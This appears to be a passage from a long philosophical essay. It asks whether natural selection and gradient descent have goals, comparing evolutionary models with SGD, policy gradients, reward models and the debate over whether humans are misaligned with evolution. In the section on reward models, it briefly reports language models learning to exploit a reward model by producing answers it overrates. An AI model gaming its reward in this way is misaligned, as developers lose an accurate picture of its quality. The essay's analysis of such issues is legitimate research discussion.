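If seeds get harder over time and the best beak depth rises by 0.02 mm each generation, the finches end up 0.4 mm behind it, because closing 5% of that gap moves them 0.02 mm each generation. The gap never closes, but if something widens it, it shrinks back to 0.4 mm. This is the same kind of tracking as the amoeba's. Next century's seeds can't affect which birds breed now, so a population always adapts to conditions that are already changing.

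If the change is faster, the same process leads to extinction. At 0.2 mm per generation, the finches would keep pace only once the gap reached 4 mm. Suppose that a perfectly suited bird leaves 1.5 descendants in the next generation, counting half of each chick for each parent. The average bird then leaves 1.41 if the gap is 0.4 mm, but only 0.64 if it is 4 mm, and at that rate 10,000 birds dwindle to about one in 20 generations. The mean beak depth follows the equation throughout the decline. Ayala points out that selection may end in extinction for any species, and the fossil record shows that most species that ever lived died out without descendants.

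If the optimum fluctuates, the tests can identify a goal that was never optimal. Suppose the best depth alternates between 14 mm and 10 mm from one generation to the next. The population settles at about 12 mm and moves roughly a twentieth of a millimetre either side of it. It returns to 12 mm after disturbances and reaches 12 mm from any starting point, so by the usual signs 12 mm is its goal.

### When the population moves its own optimum

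In a forest, the best height for a tree depends on the height of the other trees. Suppose for simplicity that it is always 2 m more than the current average. The equation still gives the change in the average, which rises by 0.1 m per generation with the same 5% response, but the gap stays at 2 m. A forest that starts at an average of 5 m reaches 15 m after 100 generations, and one that starts at 10 m reaches 20 m, so the two never converge. A disease that lowers the average inherited height by 1 m leaves the forest permanently 1 m shorter than it would have been. This process shows no negative feedback, persistence or plasticity, even though selection always favours the trees that leave more offspring.

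Extra height has disadvantages for real trees, so suppose that the best height is 5 m plus three quarters of the current average. The forest now comes to rest at 20 m, where the optimum equals the average, and it closes half of any distance from that point in about 55 generations. It passes all three tests again. The feedback is negative when the optimum rises more slowly than the average and positive when it rises faster. For example, if the optimum is 1.5 times the average, minus 10 m, a forest at 21 m grows away from 20 m and a forest at 19 m shrinks away from it.

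The forest that settles at 20 m passes the tests for height, but its average fitness may have fallen, as it did when trees replaced the bushes. In cyclic cases such as the side-blotched lizards, a population may not stay in any one state for long.

### What Fisher's theorem guarantees

Ronald Fisher published the fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. According to the theorem, the rate at which selection increases average fitness equals the additive genetic variance in fitness at that moment.

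For example, if the two moth variants that leave three and four copies are equally common, average fitness is 3.5. In the next generation they make up 3/7 and 4/7 of the population, so average fitness rises to 25/7, or about 3.57. The increase of about 0.07 is the initial variance in fitness, 0.25, divided by the initial average, 3.5. (The division is needed when counting by whole generations.) Because a variance can't be negative, selection's contribution can't be either, and it is zero once the variants no longer differ in fitness.

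This calculation assumes that each variant keeps leaving as many copies as before. If the more successful moths eat so much that every variant leaves half a copy fewer, average fitness falls from 3.5 to 3.07. In 1972 George Price argued that Fisher had never meant to rule this out. On his reading, the theorem is exact but covers only the part of the change due to selection, which is still +0.07. Everything else, including changes in what a gene does as the genes around it change, counts as environmental change. Frequency dependence is a problem only for the common textbook reading, that average fitness itself rises.

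Neither reading makes average fitness a goal by the cybernetic tests. If a drought halves the output of both moth variants, to 1.5 and 2 copies, average fitness can climb to 2 at most and can't return to 3.5 unless the drought ends or a better variant appears. Selection also doesn't get stronger because fitness has fallen, since its contribution depends on how much the variants differ from one another, not on how far the average is from some earlier or higher level. For the finches with a fixed optimum, average fitness does rise, from about 78% to 95% of a perfectly suited bird's, and recovers if migrants lower it, but this happens because the seeds stay the same.

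If selection's goal is only that variants which leave more copies replace variants which leave fewer, the goal fits selection everywhere but gives the tests nothing to examine. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, argue that goals require the possibility of failure. Words like "try" and "aim" are informative because lions usually miss the gazelle and squirrels eat most acorns. Selection cannot fail to favour what leaves more copies, because that is what biologists mean by selection.

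Evolution can fail in this respect. In a standard model, chance eliminates a single new copy of a gene variant with a 1% advantage about 98% of the time. Selection doesn't bring back the lost variant. Another copy has to arise by mutation, and mutations occur regardless of what a population needs.

### A lineage or selection?

The philosophers who disagree about goals in evolution are partly talking about different things. In *Teleology*, McShea proposes that every goal-directed thing is directed by something larger that surrounds it, which he calls a field. For a torpedo, the field is the sound of a ship. Because the sound surrounds the torpedo, it can direct the torpedo to the ship from different starting points (plasticity) and correct its course when it strays (persistence), without any influence from the future. McShea and his co-author Gunnar Babcock apply the theory to lineages, whose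 field is their ecological surroundings. On their view, the seeds direct the evolution of the finches' beaks much as the sound directs the torpedo.

Okasha holds that Darwinism forces biologists to reject the idea that the process of evolution is "in any sense goal-directed". Organisms can still have goals. A swallow may fly south to reach somewhere warm, even though the process that produced swallows was not aiming at them. Okasha mainly has in mind the discredited belief that evolution unfolds according to a plan. Babcock and McShea also reject that belief, and they do not attribute minds to the seeds. The two sides therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, though Okasha's "in any sense" is hard to defend if the cybernetic sense of goal-directedness is genuine.

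Asking whether the finch lineage is genuinely goal-directed raises the same problem as the marble in a bowl. McShea treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree and accepts that the marble is slightly goal-directed. For Nagel, that would have made the notion useless. Yet as Suppes recounts, Nagel also left open whether the line between goal-directed and other systems has any objective basis, since people once thought that falling stones and rising smoke had goals. Okasha notes that Nagel and his opponent, the biologist Ernst Mayr, both assumed they could recognise goal-directed processes before they had a theory of them. Mayr's theory required an evolved program, chiefly in DNA, that encodes the end point. No program encodes the finches' future beak depth, so on that theory the lineage has no goal. Bedau requires that a goal bring some benefit, which would leave the case uncertain, because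 deeper beaks benefit birds and it is doubtful that a lineage has any interests of its own.

Ayala instead calls reproductive fitness the goal of natural selection, but denies that selection tends towards specific kinds of organism. In a steady environment this is compatible with Babcock and McShea's view, since the finches leave more offspring as they approach 12 mm. In the forest the two views are no longer compatible, because the trees settle at a predictable height while their average fitness goes down.

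A better argument for fitness as the goal is that the finches' beaks change when the seeds change, as a torpedo turns when the ship turns. The goal therefore seems to have been the optimal beak size, whatever that was at the time, rather than 12 mm, and the optimum is by definition the size at which finches leave the most offspring. Okasha discusses a similar question about plankton, which rise and sink in response to light but probably benefit by avoiding predators. An experimenter with a lamp can find out whether the plankton are following light or avoiding predators. The same kind of experiment on finches would show their beaks following whatever size leads to the most offspring.

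This argument works as long as something outside the population sets the optimum. It fails for the forest whose best height is always 2 m above its average, because the optimum rises exactly as fast as the average does. McShea's theory also seems to fail there, since the forest has no separate, lasting field to direct it and is mostly responding to itself. Even where the argument works, it shows only that the lineage has a goal with respect to a trait.

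That does little to support the claim that humans defected from selection's goal. The human liking for sugar, like beak depth, is a trait that moved towards its optimum in past environments, and people who now satisfy it with sucralose are displaying the result. They have departed from a goal of selection only if that goal is fitness, and the tests give much weaker support for fitness as a goal. The verdicts below include the marble for comparison.

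| Bearer and supposed goal | Negative feedback | Persistence | Plasticity | Independent variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble: the bottom of the bowl | No, its behaviour is passive | Yes | Yes | No, as Nagel intended, but yes on his last version |
| Lineage: a fixed trait optimum | Yes | Yes, while heritable variation lasts | Yes, if there is only one optimum | Yes, but so do some pendulums |
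| Lineage: a moving optimum | Yes, without prediction | Yes, with a lag, if the optimum moves slowly enough | Yes, with the same lag | Yes, but so do some pendulums |
| Lineage: an optimum that depends on its own average | Only if the optimum rises more slowly than the average | Same condition | Same condition | Doubtful, since the average fixes the optimum |
| Selection: higher average fitness | No, except in constant surroundings | No, except in constant surroundings | No, except in constant surroundings | Passing would not make up for the other failures |
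| Selection: more copies than rivals | No, there is no error to correct | Does not apply, since selection cannot stray from it | No, there is no end state | Does not apply |

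## Does gradient descent pass the tests that selection fails?

Gradient descent passes the cybernetic tests when its loss and data stay the same. A finch lineage also passes them when the best beak depth stays the same, and in a simple case the two follow the same equation.

### One weight and one beak

In the earlier example of a network with one weight, where an input of 2 should give 6, the loss is (2w − 6)² and its slope is 8(w − 3). The SGD rule, subtracting η times the slope, becomes

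new w = w + 8η(3 − w)

The best weight is 3, and each step closes a fraction 8η of the remaining gap. When η is 0.00625, that fraction is 5%, so the first step moves the weight from 1 to 1.1. In the same way, the finches' average beak size rose from 10 mm to 10.1 mm in the first generation, on its way to 12 mm. The weight reaches 2.02 after 14 steps, and the average beak size reaches 11.02 mm after 14 generations.

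The test results are therefore the same too. The correction shrinks as the error shrinks, which is negative feedback. If someone changes the weight to 2 halfway through training, it resumes moving toward 3 (persistence). It also reaches 3 whether it starts at 1 or 8 (plasticity).

The match doesn't depend on the finches. Milligan, Hayward and Sella (2025), in *When should adaptation arise from a polygenic response*, apply Lande's result to a population whose optimal trait value suddenly shifts. The result holds well if many genetic variants each affect the trait slightly, because each variant's frequency then barely has to change and the average trait closes a nearly constant fraction of its distance to the optimum each generation. *Polygenic adaptation after a sudden change in environment* adds a correction for populations in which the trait is unevenly spread around its average, because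 near the optimum selection pushes the average away from the longer tail. A single weight doesn't need this correction because it has no spread.

Gradient descent does worse than selection where the two differ in this simple case. The finches in Lande's equation can't overshoot, but gradient descent can, because an engineer can choose any η. At η = 0.3, each step covers 240% of the gap, so the weight goes from 1 to 5.8 and then to −0.92, further from 3 each time. This is the excessive correction that Rosenblueth and colleagues compared to a patient's shaking hand.

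Sampling also makes a difference, though the finches had a version of it too. Suppose the right answer to an input of 2 is 4 in half the data and 8 in the other half. Each example pulls the weight towards either 2 or 4, and with small steps the weight hovers around 3, which fits neither answer. The finches' beak depth did the same when the best depth alternated between 10 mm and 14 mm. A single step can also raise the average loss, for instance when the weight is at 3.1 and the next example pulls it towards 4. Gradient descent can therefore fail to reduce the loss, and Babcock and McShea attribute a goal to a process only if it can fail.

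A large network passes less clearly. Training runs that start from different random weights generally end with different weights, even if the models perform equally well, so training shows plasticity only if we describe the end state as a low loss. The same issue came up with the desert plants. Some starts also lead to a higher loss than others, because gradient methods can get stuck where every small change increases the loss. According to Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, noise from small samples can help a run escape.

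### How far the equivalence goes

The AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut has proved a more general connection between selection and gradient steps. In his basic model, one parent leaves an unchanged copy of itself and a mutated copy, and only one of the two survives to be the next parent. The fitter one is more likely to survive. He makes six assumptions:

- Each genome has a fixed fitness score.
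- The genome is a fixed-length list of numbers that can vary continuously.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- They are vanishingly small.
- The population never exceeds two.
- Organisms don't exchange genes.

To see why this yields a gradient step, suppose that a mutation of size 0.01 in the uphill direction replaces the original 51% of the time, and a downhill mutation of the same size does so 49% of the time. If both are equally common, the average step is 0.0001 uphill. On a slope twice as steep, the odds become 52% and 48%, and the average step doubles. Sideways mutations cancel out. So the average change points straight up the fitness slope and grows with its steepness, although nothing has measured the slope.

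Sourbut says that none of the assumptions is completely true of real evolution. Genomes are sequences of discrete letters, and some mutations are more common than others, which biases the direction of the steps. In a large population, many mutations compete at once. He can allow for large populations and gene exchange if the whole population's genes eventually mix, but this rules out the formation of new species. He considers the fixed fitness score the most important assumption, since in nature an organism's success depends on the other organisms around it. He suggests that real selection resembles SGD locally but, over longer periods, is more like a population of programs that train against each other.

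A critic of the proof thought "equivalent" was far too strong. The critic argued that when directions differ only in slope, any process that tries small changes and keeps the better ones must follow the slope on average, because nothing else could give it a direction. The noise also differs. If each training example pushes two weights up together or down together, and the pushes cancel over the whole dataset, the weights rise and fall together under SGD but wander independently in Sourbut's model, where the mutations are random and the overall slope is flat. Sourbut acknowledged that he hadn't shown the noise to be equivalent, but thought this was minor.

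His other answer was that varied environments could take the place of varied data. The philosopher Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, builds such variation into his derivation. He follows a small group of asexual organisms whose genotypes form a bell curve with mean φ and variance σ². Each generation's environment supplies its own fitness function F, much as each sample of data supplies its own loss, and the mean changes by

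σ² × (slope of log F at φ)

The variance is the learning rate. If each environment favours both of two traits or neither, the traits now rise and fall together, as the critic's weights do. Mutation would steadily increase the variance, so Grimmer limits it by following a random part of the group, which introduces chance drift of a definite size. He argues that SGD with this drift added faithfully simulates one lineage. Recovering the whole population takes many such runs, weighted by how well each lineage has done.

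This is a better match than Sourbut's, but it also requires that fitness not depend on the rest of the population, so it leaves out the trees and the side-blotched lizards. Frank takes a third, broader approach. He divides any update into a force, a rescaling of that force, a bias and noise, and shows that both natural selection and SGD fit the pattern. But so do Newton's method, Bayesian updating and most other learning algorithms, and Frank describes the starting point as a way of writing down change. Fitting such a general equation can't show that natural selection and SGD share a goal, or that either has one.

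The mathematics shows only that selection and SGD can make the same kind of update. So if only SGD is goal-directed, it must be because its criterion is more stable or is represented somewhere, not because of the form of its updates.

### An objective that the code can leave out

Representation looks like the easier difference to defend, because a programmer can point to the loss. But even SGD doesn't strictly need one. In the one-weight example with η at 0.05, a programmer could write

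w = w + 0.2 × (6 − 2w)

and get exactly the same training run. The squared error appears nowhere in this line. Developers usually do compute the loss, and they watch it to see how training is going, but the update only needs the slope. What they compute is also the loss on the current sample. The average over every input the model might meet, which is what they hope to reduce, is something they can only estimate.

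The line of code that Fowler's commenter offered for finding 1/√x is a purer case:

y = y × (1.5 − x·y²/2)

The line comes from Newton's method, which finds where a function f equals zero by repeatedly subtracting f/f′ from a guess, where f′ is the slope of f. Here f is 1/y² − x and its slope is −2/y³, so each step replaces y with y + (1/y² − x)·y³/2, which simplifies to the line above. The programmer did this algebra in advance, so the expression 1/y² − x does not appear in the line.

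Yet the code passes the tests within limits, and the missing expression doesn't affect the results. With x at 4, it reached 0.5 from a start of 0.4, and it also gets there from 0.3, passing through about 0.396, 0.470 and 0.497. If someone changes x from 4 to 1 partway through, it moves toward 1 instead. But with x at 4 and a start of 1.2, it produces numbers that keep growing in magnitude, so it has plasticity only within a certain range.

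Policy-gradient methods, which developers use to train language models by reward, leave out an objective in a less obvious way. Say that a program answers a question with A or B, and that it picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w is a weight. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns nothing. After each answer, the code adds to w

η × reward × (slope of the log-probability of that answer)

For A the last factor is 1 − p. If p is 0.2, the program picks A one time in five and w then goes up by 0.8η. The other four times the reward is zero and w stays put. The average change is 0.16η. Now consider the objective, the average reward, which in this case is just p. The slope of p with respect to w is p(1 − p), which is also 0.16. So the updates climb the average reward, on average, without any line of code that calculates it. (The factor p(1 − p) also sets how fast the fitter of two moth variants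 spreads.)

The criterion is still written down, because the code contains the reward for each answer. This makes the process easier to inspect and redirect. A programmer who swaps the two rewards will get a model that prefers B, although someone who replaced the seeds on the finches' island could also redirect the evolution of their beaks. But a written objective doesn't make a process any better at returning to its path, so it doesn't affect the result of a test that ignores internal construction.

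### When the criterion moves

Stability is a better candidate for the difference, at least in the first stage of training a language model. Developers train the model to predict each successive piece of a large body of text. The samples vary from step to step, but the model's progress doesn't change the text or how the loss scores a prediction. If someone damages the weights and the loss rises, more training on the same text will usually lower it again. Average fitness behaved like this only in constant surroundings, which engineers maintain during this stage of training.

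Other kinds of training are less steady. A minimal version of the adversarial pair mentioned earlier, a faker and a detector, has one weight for each, x and y, with x changing so as to lower the product xy and y so as to raise it:

new x = x − 0.1y  
new y = y + 0.1x

If both weights were zero, neither would move. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, they circle this balance point in about 63 steps and end the lap 37% further from it. Each weight follows its slope exactly, and the product xy can be written in the code. But no negative feedback pulls the pair towards the balance point, so it doesn't return when pushed away. Smaller steps bring the path closer to an endless circle, like that of the ball in Fowler's Lazy River. Engineers can damp these cycles, but the example shows that an explicit objective doesn't guarantee goal-directed behaviour.

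In self-play, a program plays against its current self, so it wins half the time, counting a draw as half a win. This score stays the same even after a month of training has made the program far stronger, so it doesn't measure progress. Average fitness was just as misleading for the trees. Engineers measure progress by testing the program against saved earlier versions. Richard Lenski and his colleagues have done the equivalent with bacteria since 1988. They freeze samples as the populations evolve and later revive the ancestors to compete with their descendants. The descendants usually win easily in the constant conditions of the laboratory, but in rock-paper-scissors the newest strategy may lose to an older one.

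Human feedback can move the criterion too, though the model need not alternate between two styles as Fowler imagined. Suppose we score the formality of a model's prose from 0 to 10, and raters who have just read prose at level z prefer level 10 − z. After reading level 8 they prefer level 2, so a model that jumped straight to 2 would then have to jump back to 8. But if each update closes only 5% of the gap between the model's level and the level raters prefer, the model settles at 5, and does so faster than if the raters' preference had never changed. If raters instead always want slightly more enthusiasm than they last saw, the model keeps getting more enthusiastic and never settles, like the forest whose best height is always 2 m above its average.

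Developers seldom ask people to judge every answer during training. They train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to score well with it. The language model may come to produce answers that the reward model overrates. One remedy is to collect human judgments of the new answers and train a new reward model on them. Replacing the reward model in this way makes the criterion unstable by definition, because the language model's earlier answers affect what training rewards next.

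More recent methods have reduced this problem for some tasks but not removed it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, released in January 2025, on mathematics and programming problems whose answers software could check. It avoided a learned reward model for these tasks, partly because the language model might learn to exploit it. General helpfulness has no answer to check, so DeepSeek still used reward models for it when training the related model R1. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, judged some of its own answers against written standards, and its developers kept updating the judge during training.

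Even with checkable answers, the training signal in DeepSeek's method is relative. The model answers each question several times, and an answer counts for more the further its reward is above the group's average. With 16 attempts, a correct answer gets a weight of 1 if half the group is right, about 0.26 if 15 are right and 0 if all of them are. Natural selection also stops when the variants no longer differ in fitness. But the standard for a correct answer stays the same, just as the standard of leaving more copies than rivals stays the same when a rival dies out.

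| Set-up | Negative feedback, persistence and plasticity | Criterion written or computed | Stable criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finches with a fixed optimum | Yes | No | Yes |
| One weight, fixed loss and data | Yes, if the steps are small enough | Optional, since the slope is enough | Yes |
| Large network, fixed loss and data | Largely, for a low loss but not for particular weights | Usually, one sample at a time | Yes |
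| Two networks in competition | Not reliably, since the pair may circle | Yes | The rule is, but not what satisfies it |
| Self-play | Not for the score against itself, but often for strength against fixed opponents | Yes, in the rules of the game | The rule is, but not the best strategy |
| Human raters whose standard shifts | Depends on how the standard responds | Only in the raters' judgments | No |
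| Reward model that developers replace | At best towards whichever model is in use | Yes | No |

### The rule, the set-up and the developers

One defender of the argument from evolution has replied to critics that gradient descent has no goals either and merely optimizes. The defender compares the people who start it to an alien who seeded the Earth with its first replicator. They may have wanted something, but on this view what they wanted is irrelevant.

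The reply is right about the update rule. "Subtract η times the slope" specifies no end state, so the tests can't be applied until someone supplies a loss. If the sign of the loss is reversed, the same rule will make a model worse instead of better. The rule is similar in this way to the bare principle that variants which leave more copies replace those which leave fewer.

Unlike the gradient descent rule alone, a whole training set-up, with a computer running the rule on a particular loss and particular data, has an end state and may return to its path when disturbed. Its users chose the loss, but this doesn't show that only they have a goal. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees even while the person who chose that temperature is out.

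Developers have goals in the ordinary sense, and these can conflict with the goal of the set-up. In 2019, for example, OpenAI researchers were using human ratings to train GPT-2, an early language model, when a change in their code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the training had finished, so the set-up kept correcting the model towards an outcome that none of them wanted.

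Developers correct kinds of errors that the training set-up cannot correct itself. They fix a reversed sign, replace a reward model that the language model has learned to exploit, or go back to a saved copy after a fault has ruined the weights. If we count the developers as part of the system, it can persist towards an end state even when the loss function changes. But much of that persistence comes from the developers, who know what they want, so it should not be credited to gradient descent.

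If we compare like with like, this makes it hard to argue that gradient descent has a goal and natural selection does not. If having a goal requires a mind, neither has one. On the cybernetic tests, a training run with a fixed loss has a goal, and so does the finch lineage while the seeds stay the same. The clearest difference is that training has developers, who can keep a criterion fixed or replace it for their own reasons.

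## Is it enough that selection behaves as if it had a goal?

Biologists often describe organisms as if they were trying to spread their genes, without supposing that a cactus or an ant actually has that goal. The argument from human evolution could perhaps treat selection the same way. It would then require only that selection behaves as if it aimed at fitness and that humans fall short of what that aim implies. Such a goal can give the argument a standard of comparison. But several goals fit the history of life about equally well, and whether humans have departed from "selection's goal" depends heavily on which one we pick.

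### Cacti, ants and Mother Nature

An as-if goal is one that people ascribe to a thing because it helps predict or explain what the thing does, without claiming that anything literally has the goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. Someone could in principle predict a chess program's next move by tracing the currents in the computer or studying the code, but it is far easier to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for a good move. If its opponent leaves a queen undefended, the program will probably take it. For Dennett, reliable predictions like this justify talking about what the program wants.

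The stance also works on creatures that think very little. In a review of Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch describes *Forelius pusillus*, a Brazilian ant. Each evening, some workers seal the nest entrance from the outside, and they do not survive the cold night. An observer could make sense of this by assuming that the ants were trying to spread their genes, but not by assuming that each was trying to stay alive. Sealing the entrance hides the nest and so protects the workers' sisters, who share many of their genes.

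Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes two ways of thinking. Type 1 thinking treats an organism or something else that evolved as the agent. Wilson, in his review of the book, gives the example of a cactus that grows spines as a strategy for surviving. Type 2 thinking treats natural selection itself as the agent, as when people say that Mother Nature chose the spiniest cacti.

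Okasha thinks it is justified to treat an organism as an agent when it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single goal, its fitness. Some flowering plants partly lack this unity. Their mitochondria have a few genes of their own, which are generally passed on through seeds but not pollen. A mitochondrial gene that stops the plant from making pollen can therefore spread if the plant then makes more seeds, even though most of the plant's other genes can no longer be passed on through pollen. Stopping pollen production makes sense as a goal of the mitochondrial gene but not of the plant. Wilson objects that hardly any organism is free of such conflicts, and that people count as agents although their aims often clash. He suggests that unity of purpose is a matter of degree, which seems right, but then it doesn't give biologists an exact point at which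 to stop treating the plant as the agent.

Okasha is much warier of treating selection as an agent. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that this habit probably does more harm than good, because it has often led people to see selection as a goal-directed process, though he notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin defends it. The mathematics also gives the habit little support. Okasha reviewed the main models in which selection maximizes fitness and found that they need assumptions that real populations do not always satisfy. A biologist who pictured selection as an agent pursuing high fitness would sometimes predict that fitness would rise when it in fact fell, as with the trees. Treating a cactus as an agent is less risky, because the biologist can check whether the spines help.

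Some philosophers distrust both habits. Peter Godfrey-Smith has called the agential view of evolution "something of a trap", useful in places but hard to stop using once one has started. Dennett replied that he expected many embarrassing examples in Godfrey-Smith's book but found none. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, considers Dennett's complaint fair and tries to supply the missing examples.

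The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner thinks that Okasha worries too much about whether the description is accurate. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), Gardner points out that biologists who study rabbit populations use equations that allow for fractions of a rabbit. He thinks a fiction should be judged by whether it yields testable predictions. The number of eggs a bird should lay, for example, depends on what the eggs are supposed to achieve and for whom. A biologist who wants to predict that number has to name an agent and a goal, even if she doubts that any real bird lays the ideal number.

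Gardner also believes that theory can be used to identify the right agent. He reads Fisher's fundamental theorem as showing that the agent is the individual organism and that its goal is fitness, or inclusive fitness where relatives affect one another. A group counts as an agent only when there is little or no selection within it, as in a clone. Okasha answered that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher. That seems fair, since the theorem describes how an average changes and doesn't involve an agent. But Gardner's point about prediction doesn't depend on this reading of Fisher.

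Both sides of this exchange defend as-if goals for organisms, but the argument from evolution appears to need something slightly different. A cactus that behaves as if it sought fitness has not departed from any goal. But humans also have real desires, so we can compare the goals they actually pursue with the goal that makes sense of how their bodies and brains are built. This comparison doesn't require treating selection as an agent.

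According to a commenter on Soares's essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, researchers before the 1980s often modelled animals as maximizers of inclusive fitness, and the models worked well in studies of how animals search for food. Few researchers took them as descriptions of how animals decide. In the late 1980s, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected the idea for psychology and replaced it with a collection of specific adaptations, each of which responds to something that used to go along with fitness, such as food, mates or kin. On their account, fitness explains why people have these adaptations, but the adaptations don't track fitness itself.

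### Goals that nothing could miss

An as-if goal can be assigned to any process unless something restricts which goals count. Someone could claim that wind and rain behaved as if they aimed at exactly the rock they produced, and no observation could refute the claim. To show that humans have departed from a goal, defenders of the argument need one that they can state before they know the outcome, that stays the same when the surroundings change, and that some possible outcomes would fail to meet. The rock example meets none of these conditions. Nobody could have described the goal without seeing the rock, different weather would have produced a different rock and therefore a different goal, and any rock would have counted as a success.

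"Light wings" is a better goal to attribute to selection in moths, because it can be stated in advance and dark moths would count as failures. But it fails because soot made selection favour dark wings instead. A commenter on Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* shows how to repair goals of this kind. If a species moves from a cold place to a warm one, selection first favours long fur and then short fur, but we can also say that it favoured "long fur if cold, short fur if warm" the whole time. With enough clauses, the commenter argues, the rule becomes equivalent to inclusive fitness. However, people can write clauses only for surroundings they have thought of, whereas "leaves more copies than its rivals" already covers the rest, as it covered soot before there were factories.

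The cybernetic tests can't be usefully applied to selection if its supposed goal is leaving more copies, because selection can't favour anything else. They can be applied to an organism with that goal, since an organism can easily do something that leaves fewer copies. This is another reason to ascribe the as-if goal to organisms and not to selection.

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell defines the goal of an optimization process more loosely, as whatever quantity gives the direction in which the process has been moving things. A critic who writes as TekhneMakre called this a "retcon", which means rewriting the earlier part of a story to fit the later part. If people can declare that a search was always for its most striking result, then no search can ever go wrong. The objection is correct about the definition, but Cannell does commit to counting one outcome,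 extinction, as failure. He argues that if intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, there might be ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or by the ancestors of elephants, but archaeologists have found none.

Even goals that people could have stated in advance can be impossible to tell apart. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave three examples in the comments on Cannell's post. The history of life looks exactly as it would if evolution had been maximizing copies of genes in physical DNA, copies in either DNA or accurate computer simulations, or copies in any format that works the way DNA does. The goal of the agent trained on red doors was ambiguous in the same way, and only blue doors could resolve it. The equivalent test for genes would be people moving themselves out of DNA, which has never happened. Contraception is a failure under all three goals, though.

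### What counts as a copy

The number of DNA molecules is the easiest candidate goal to reject. Laboratories around the world have grown cancer cells from Henrietta Lacks since 1951, so by this count she is one of the most successful people who ever lived, regardless of what her children did. Selection has never favoured idle copies like these. By the same count, humanity has done extremely well so far but would fail completely if everyone switched from DNA to another medium.

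Gardner thinks the gene with an agenda is a physical piece of DNA, because biologists speak of conflict between the genes an animal got from its mother and those it got from its father. The same variant may come from the mother in one animal and from the father in another, so the conflict must be between particular pieces of DNA rather than between variants. But on his view, each piece acts as if its goal were to help other pieces that carry the same variant, which is inclusive fitness on a smaller scale. It does not act as if its goal were to increase the total amount of DNA.

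The spread of inherited traits, in whatever medium, is a better candidate. Soares asks parents whether they would protest that their children's move to silicon would destroy almost everything of value. He expects most would not. The test by this standard is whether the children still take after the family, as with the treatment that replaces a child's DNA. Cannell suggests that such a change might even preserve and multiply the information in human genes, if the descendants ran simulations of their ancestors.

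This candidate needs limits, or it excludes almost nothing. If a trait is anything that one person can copy from another, a childless songwriter succeeds when other people hum her tunes. TekhneMakre uses the name General Evolution for the broad process in which patterns that get copied become common, and argues that it contributed little to the design of humans, which came mostly from selection among rivals within the human lineage. If we count only what children inherit from their parents, the candidate comes close to inclusive fitness, and contraception counts against it in the same way.

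### Offers that a fitness maximizer would accept

Soares's main argument that people do not maximize inclusive fitness uses two hypothetical offers. In the first, a surgeon would replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that calculates more reliably where to find safe places with plenty of food. The surgeon would also adjust the person's attractiveness to compensate, in case potential mates like people who enjoy art. In the second, someone would kill the person and reassemble the same atoms into a thing that spreads the person's genes as effectively as those atoms can. A maximizer of inclusive fitness would eagerly accept both offers and consider the second one of the best anybody could make, but most people would find the second horrible.

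The offers show that people do not value fitness above everything else. They are weaker evidence of how much fitness people give up in ordinary life, and Soares concedes that probably no small change to human psychology would raise a person's fitness dramatically, because selection would already have produced it. TekhneMakre gives evidence closer to everyday behaviour, including men's lack of interest in sperm banks and the many couples who could easily raise a child but take care not to conceive one. The fitness given up can be large. A man with two children passes on one copy of a given gene on average, and he would pass on 15 more if his donated sperm led to 30 more children.

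Cannell and TekhneMakre debated this in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue from October 2023. Cannell argued that some people do pursue fitness very hard, including men who committed crimes to father more children through sperm donation. TekhneMakre accepted a few such cases and thought Genghis Khan was probably another, but considered them rare.

Cannell's better reply is that a brain running on about 20 watts cannot work out how each action will affect the spread of its genes, so an efficient design would use hunger, lust and love of one's children as substitutes. This answers anyone who counts people as defecting from fitness merely because they think about dinner and not about genes. But it does not explain why a man has no interest in donating to a sperm bank when he can see, with very little computation, that donating would give him more children.

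Cannell also pointed out that some individuals in every species fail to reproduce. In many species only a small fraction ever do, and selection could not work if all of them did equally well. TekhneMakre answered that it matters whether the individual would have succeeded by trying. A male seal that loses every fight on the beach and a man who decides against children both leave no offspring, but only the seal was trying to. Cannell considers the reason irrelevant, because a decision not to reproduce is just the failure of one more organ, the brain. That is true if we are only counting descendants. But the argument from evolution rests on the claim that humans came to want something other than fitness, so it matters why someone left no descendants.

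Most people have departed from inclusive fitness in the sense that they knowingly pass up easy ways to raise it. How far they have departed depends on where they live, because someone with the same desires has fewer chances to pass up in a place with no sperm banks or contraception.

### Eight billion people

Cannell thinks this misses the main fact about humans, their number. If a typical great ape species scores 1 for fitness, he says, humans score more than 10,000. That is about right for population, since a few hundred thousand chimpanzees live in the wild and there are more than eight billion people. One commenter preferred to measure total body mass, by which only cattle exceed humans, and only because people breed them for food. Cannell concludes that evolution provides an example of successful alignment, because humans have spent about 10,000 years using their brains to reshape the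 world to suit themselves, and the result is excellent by the standard of fitness.

He is right that humans have not departed from this goal so far, but selection does not behave as if population size were its goal. In TekhneMakre's example, as with the trees that replaced the bushes, carriers of a new variant always leave more offspring than their rivals, but each copy makes life slightly harder for everybody. Suppose the population grew by 5% each generation before the variant appeared, and shrinks by 5% each generation once every animal carries it. After another 50 generations, about 8% of the population is left. Selection would also have eliminated a variant that helped the whole population but slightly disadvantaged its carriers.

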